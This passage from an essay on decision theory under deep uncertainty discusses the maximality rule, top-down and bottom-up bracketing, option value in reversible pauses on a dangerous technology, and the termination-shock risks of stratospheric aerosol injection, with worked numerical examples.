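With a range of 30–80%, the government may choose any option, which is a small-scale version of the problem Mogensen raised. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) think a stricter rule would be out of place if we judge only by consequences, because they see no reason to forbid any option when none has better consequences than the others.

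The rule can also permit an option that is never the best. Suppose running the pause reduced its value by an extra 0.012. Having no ban would then be better than the pause when p is below 64%, and the full ban would be better than the pause when p is above about 62%. At every probability, at least one of these options would be better than the pause. But neither would be better across the whole range from 30% to 80%, so the rule would still permit the pause.

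The rule also allows the losing series of swaps described earlier. A government that cannot say whether open development would be better or worse might close a good inspectorate, then set up a slightly worse one a few years later. Kollin and colleagues answer this with "wise choice", a principle from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. Before taking the first step, the government discards any plan that leads to a worse result than another available plan. It may keep the inspectorate or close it for good, but it may not close it and later set up a worse one. This works for a single careful planner, but a new government that does not feel bound by its predecessor's plan could still set up the worse inspectorate after the good one has closed.

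### Setting aside what we are clueless about

Bracketing, which came up in the essay competition, is a way to choose even when the maximality rule permits every option. Kollin and colleagues illustrate it with a choice that Mogensen discussed, between a charity that distributes malaria nets and one that grants wishes to critically ill children.

| Who is affected | Nets | Wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 |
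| Critically ill child | 0 | 1 |
| Future people, if resources run out | −100 | −100 |
| Future people, if resources last | 50 | 50 |

The chance that resources run out is 30% if we pay for wishes, and between 30% and 80% if we pay for nets, because saving children may increase the population. Counting future people, wishes are worth 6 and nets are worth between −60 and +15. The maximality rule permits either gift. If we set aside future people, nets are worth 10 and wishes 1, so we should pay for nets, which is what most people would have chosen before this analysis.

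Kollin and colleagues describe two versions of the idea. In one, bottom-up bracketing, we go through the people affected one by one, leave out everyone for whom we can't tell which option is better, and add up the effects on everyone else. This sometimes gives an absurd answer. Suppose policy A gives 1 unit to Ann and 10 units to either Bea or Carl, but we have no idea which. Policy B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 units to whichever of the other two would have missed out under A. We can't tell which policy is better for Bea or which is better for Carl, so we leave both of them out and choose A because it is better for Ann. Yet B produces 20 units in total and A only 11 in either case.

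Top-down bracketing avoids this by looking for the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. It is clear for Ann, Bea and Carl taken together, so we choose B. Kollin and colleagues prefer this version because it always agrees with the ordinary comparison of totals when that comparison is clear. The bottom-up version also depends on how we divide people up. If we counted Bea and Carl as one household, it would favour B as well.

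Both versions can lead us in a circle. In the next example, we have no idea whether it will rain.

| Option | Dan | Eve, if it rains | Eve, if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Y | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 20 |

We can't tell whether X or Y is better for Eve, so we set her aside and choose X because it is better for Dan. By the same reasoning, we choose Y over Z. But Z is clearly better than X in total, by 10 to 4 if it rains and by 20 to 12 if it doesn't. Someone with these rankings might accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Kollin and colleagues reply that we should use wise choice to discard the bad plans before we bracket. In the case they examine, this leads to Y and avoids the losing trades.

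They admit that their solution may fail to recommend gathering information even when doing so is obviously sensible. A reader of the forum version of *Bracketing Cluelessness* raises the similar problem that we may set aside the value of the information along with the effects it is about. This is a serious weakness for drastic interventions, because finding out more is often the best thing a government can do.

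Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours helping people in the near future, since we are usually more clueless about later generations. Greaves and MacAskill argue that the case for protecting the distant future holds even with imprecise probabilities, because work on AI risk would save more than 0.001 lives per $100 on any reasonable probability. Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident, because efforts to prevent a catastrophe can backfire. For example, cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and research on new pathogens could help someone make a weapon.

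In the earlier example with four options, the foreseen effects were +2 for licensing, +6 for the ban and −20 for the preventive war. A government that brackets the side effects would reject the war, which is a welcome result, since the war's deaths are foreseen and its benefits are only speculative. But it would also choose the ban over licensing, even though the ban might turn out to be worth −2 and licensing is worth at least +1. So bracketing does not always favour caution, because it can hide how much larger one option's unknown effects are than another's.

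### Keeping the ability to stop

These rules give a plan no credit for letting people change their minds unless somebody includes that possibility in the numbers. Option value is the extra value of being able to choose later with better information. The figures for the pause assumed it would end on schedule whatever happened. Now suppose governments learn during the pause whether delay is helping, and turn the pause into a full ban if it is. The pause is then worth 0.95 instead of 0.93 if delay helps, and still 0.88 if it backfires. It becomes the best option when p is between 29% and 89%, compared with 40% to 73% before.

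This improvement depends on governments reading the evidence correctly. Suppose they misread it 20% of the time, so they sometimes let the pause lapse when delay helps and sometimes extend it into a ban worth 0.80 when delay backfires. The pause then beats no ban only when p is above 44%, a higher threshold than for a pause that always ends on schedule. When p is below 50%, governments would do better to give up the power to extend the pause.

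Governments are more likely to read the evidence correctly if they decide beforehand what to look for. Signs that a pause is backfiring might include purchases of laboratory equipment with no known user, scientists who stop publishing, or states that turn inspectors away. Signs that it is helping might include fewer accidents and safety tests that catch faults they used to miss. Governments should also decide in advance how strong each sign must be to end the pause, because once it begins, the officials who run it will have jobs and reputations to protect. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) give the example of a "safety valve" on emission cuts, which ensures that the cuts happen but stops them from becoming too expensive.

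Somebody must also decide what happens by default if people cannot agree. Ord prefers a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause because work resumes automatically after a pause, whereas society must be persuaded to lift a moratorium. He accepts that a moratorium could provoke a backlash, or leave many developers just below the permitted limit and ready to race when it ends. It could also become normal and easier to maintain. An automatic end protects against a ban that nobody can remove, and an automatic extension protects against restarting too early, so the better default depends on which mistake would be harder to correct.

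Being easy to reverse can also weaken an intervention. If companies expect a pause to end in a year, they may keep their staff and equipment and wait, so the pause will achieve less than a ban they expect to last. And some interventions can't be tested on a small scale. For example, a state can't test an attack on its rival's weapons factories by bombing just one, because that would already start the war.

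### A test case: cooling the planet

Stratospheric aerosol injection is a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere from aircraft. The particles would mask the warming from greenhouse gases without removing the gases. If the spraying had masked a lot of warming and then suddenly stopped, temperatures would rise quickly towards the level they would have reached without it, which researchers call termination shock. SRM360's *What is termination shock* cites an estimate that species would then have to move almost three times faster than under moderate warming to stay in suitable habitats.

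Parker and Irvine (2018) argue in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* that a termination shock requires a large amount of cooling, a sudden stop and an interruption of many months or longer. They therefore disagree with some critics, who say that spraying can never be stopped once it begins. Climate models suggest that about half of the eventual warming would arrive within ten years of a sudden stop. The table applies that fraction to different amounts of cooling and also gives the time needed to phase out the spraying gradually.

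| Cooling in place | Extra warming in the decade after a sudden stop | Time to phase it out at 0.2°C a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1°C | 0.05°C | 5 years |
| 0.4°C | 0.2°C | 20 years |
| 1°C | 0.5°C | 50 years |
| 2°C | 1°C | 100 years |

The underlying warming from greenhouse gases would add to this, peaking at about 0.2°C a decade in an optimistic emissions scenario and about 0.5°C a decade in an extreme one. Parker and Irvine take a few tenths of a degree as the most cooling that people could safely switch off at once.

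Parker and Irvine also think that larger programmes could survive most disruptions. About 92% of the particles would still be in the upper atmosphere a month after spraying stopped, and just over half after eight months, so governments would have several months to resume. They estimate that a very large programme would cost about $50 billion to set up and $12.5 billion a year to run. China or the United States could lose 70% of its economy and still restart the programme alone for less than 1% of what was left. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%. If several countries kept spare aircraft, no single country could end the cooling against the others' wishes.

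Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming*, are less reassured, because some disasters would hit every country's aircraft together. A solar storm as strong as the one in 1859 could damage power grids, satellites and aircraft electronics around the world for months or years. Suppose five countries each keep their own fleet, and each fleet has a 10% chance of failing in a crisis. If the failures are independent, all five fail in one crisis in 100,000. But if a storm that disables all five has a 1% chance of happening each decade, the chance of at least one over a century is nearly 10%, and keeping spare aircraft does not reduce it.

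Nuclear war could bring both dangers, first extra cooling from smoke and then a termination shock. Tang and Kemp also doubt that governments struggling with a severe pandemic would use the months of grace sensibly, given how they competed for vaccines during COVID-19. Parker and Irvine accept that a global catastrophe could end the programme. They think capable states would be absurdly reckless not to prepare, but they cite the flooding of New Orleans and the Fukushima accident as cases where people took too few precautions.

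Tang and Kemp agree with Parker and Irvine more than their papers' titles suggest. Tang and Kemp consider the risks of a small, well-coordinated programme negligible, but call heavy reliance on the technology imprudent. The two pairs disagree mainly about how governments would behave in a catastrophe. Tang and Kemp think heavy use makes the likely outcomes of climate change milder and the unlikely ones much worse. Suppose heavy use improves the world by 5 units if all goes well and makes it 50 units worse if a disaster forces the programme to stop. Its expected value is then positive only if the chance of a forced stop is below about 9%. With the storm risk just assumed, a century-long programme would be slightly over that limit.

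A maximin rule would reject heavy use in this example whatever the probabilities. Parker and Irvine object to judging the technology by its worst case without asking how likely that case is. Tang and Kemp themselves question whether maximin is a prudent way to compare the cooling with climate change, given how uncertain both are. They also question which baseline to use, because the cooling might weaken governments' resolve to cut emissions.

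Later work has made politics look more important. Sanderson, Baur and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary climate scenarios can ignore sudden policy changes because the climate responds slowly to emissions, so short-term fluctuations average out. But the climate would respond to changes in spraying within a few years, so an election or a recession could affect global temperature. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* reports an economic model in which the cooling is beneficial only if governments also cut emissions strongly, the risk of failure is extremely low and the programme ends gradually. By early 2026 researchers were also asking whether an opposing state could release substances that make the particles grow and fall out of the sky sooner. If so, even several countries with spare aircraft might not be able to guarantee the cooling.

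The technology seems well suited to small steps. Governments could cap the cooling at 0.4°C, require a new decision for each further tenth of a degree, and agree to stop if rainfall or the ozone layer changed by more than a set amount. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which in 2025 announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, required any outdoor experiments to be small, limited in time and reversible.

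But people may not learn much from a step small enough to reverse. The average temperature differed by only about 0.1°C between 1997–2006 and 2007–2016, partly because of natural variation, and local rainfall varies far more. After a few tenths of a degree of cooling, people might still be unable to tell whether the spraying had caused a particular drought. Parker and Irvine call for research on how much cooling is needed before people can reliably detect the effect of stopping it.

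There would also be little time to learn. If greenhouse gases kept adding 0.2°C a decade and governments used the particles to hold the temperature steady, the cooling would reach the 0.4°C cap after 20 years. Governments would then have to accept further warming or give up the ability to stop at once. Parker and Irvine concede that the arrangement that makes a sudden stop unlikely could also trap people the cooling harms, especially if they are poor and have little political influence. A stopping condition protects them only if the countries with the aircraft would honour it.

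### Waiting is also a choice

A government that puts off a decision until it knows more has chosen the baseline for the time being, and it may not have the same options later. Suppose officials are evenly divided on whether delaying the dangerous technology would help, and ten years of study would settle the question. They would then impose the full ban if delay helps and do nothing if it doesn't, and the future would be worth 0.93 on average. But each year somebody might finish the technology, which would make a ban pointless and leave the future worth 0.90.

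If the chance of this is 5% a year, there is a 60% chance that the ban is still possible after ten years, and waiting is worth 0.918. That is slightly better than starting now with the extendable pause, which is worth 0.915 if governments read the evidence correctly. If the chance is 10% a year, waiting is worth only 0.910 and the pause is better. The example may also overstate the value of waiting, because it assumes that people can learn whether states would obey a ban without trying one.

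The same problem applies to cooling the planet. While governments wait, greenhouse gases accumulate, so reaching any given temperature later will take more cooling. If they then act in an emergency, they will be tempted to skip the slow increase and careful monitoring that let them detect harm early. Starting small now is also risky, because politicians might use even a few tenths of a degree of cooling as an excuse to delay emissions cuts. Governments that decide to wait could use the time to study regional effects, agree on who may order a stop, and cut emissions so that less cooling has to be maintained later.
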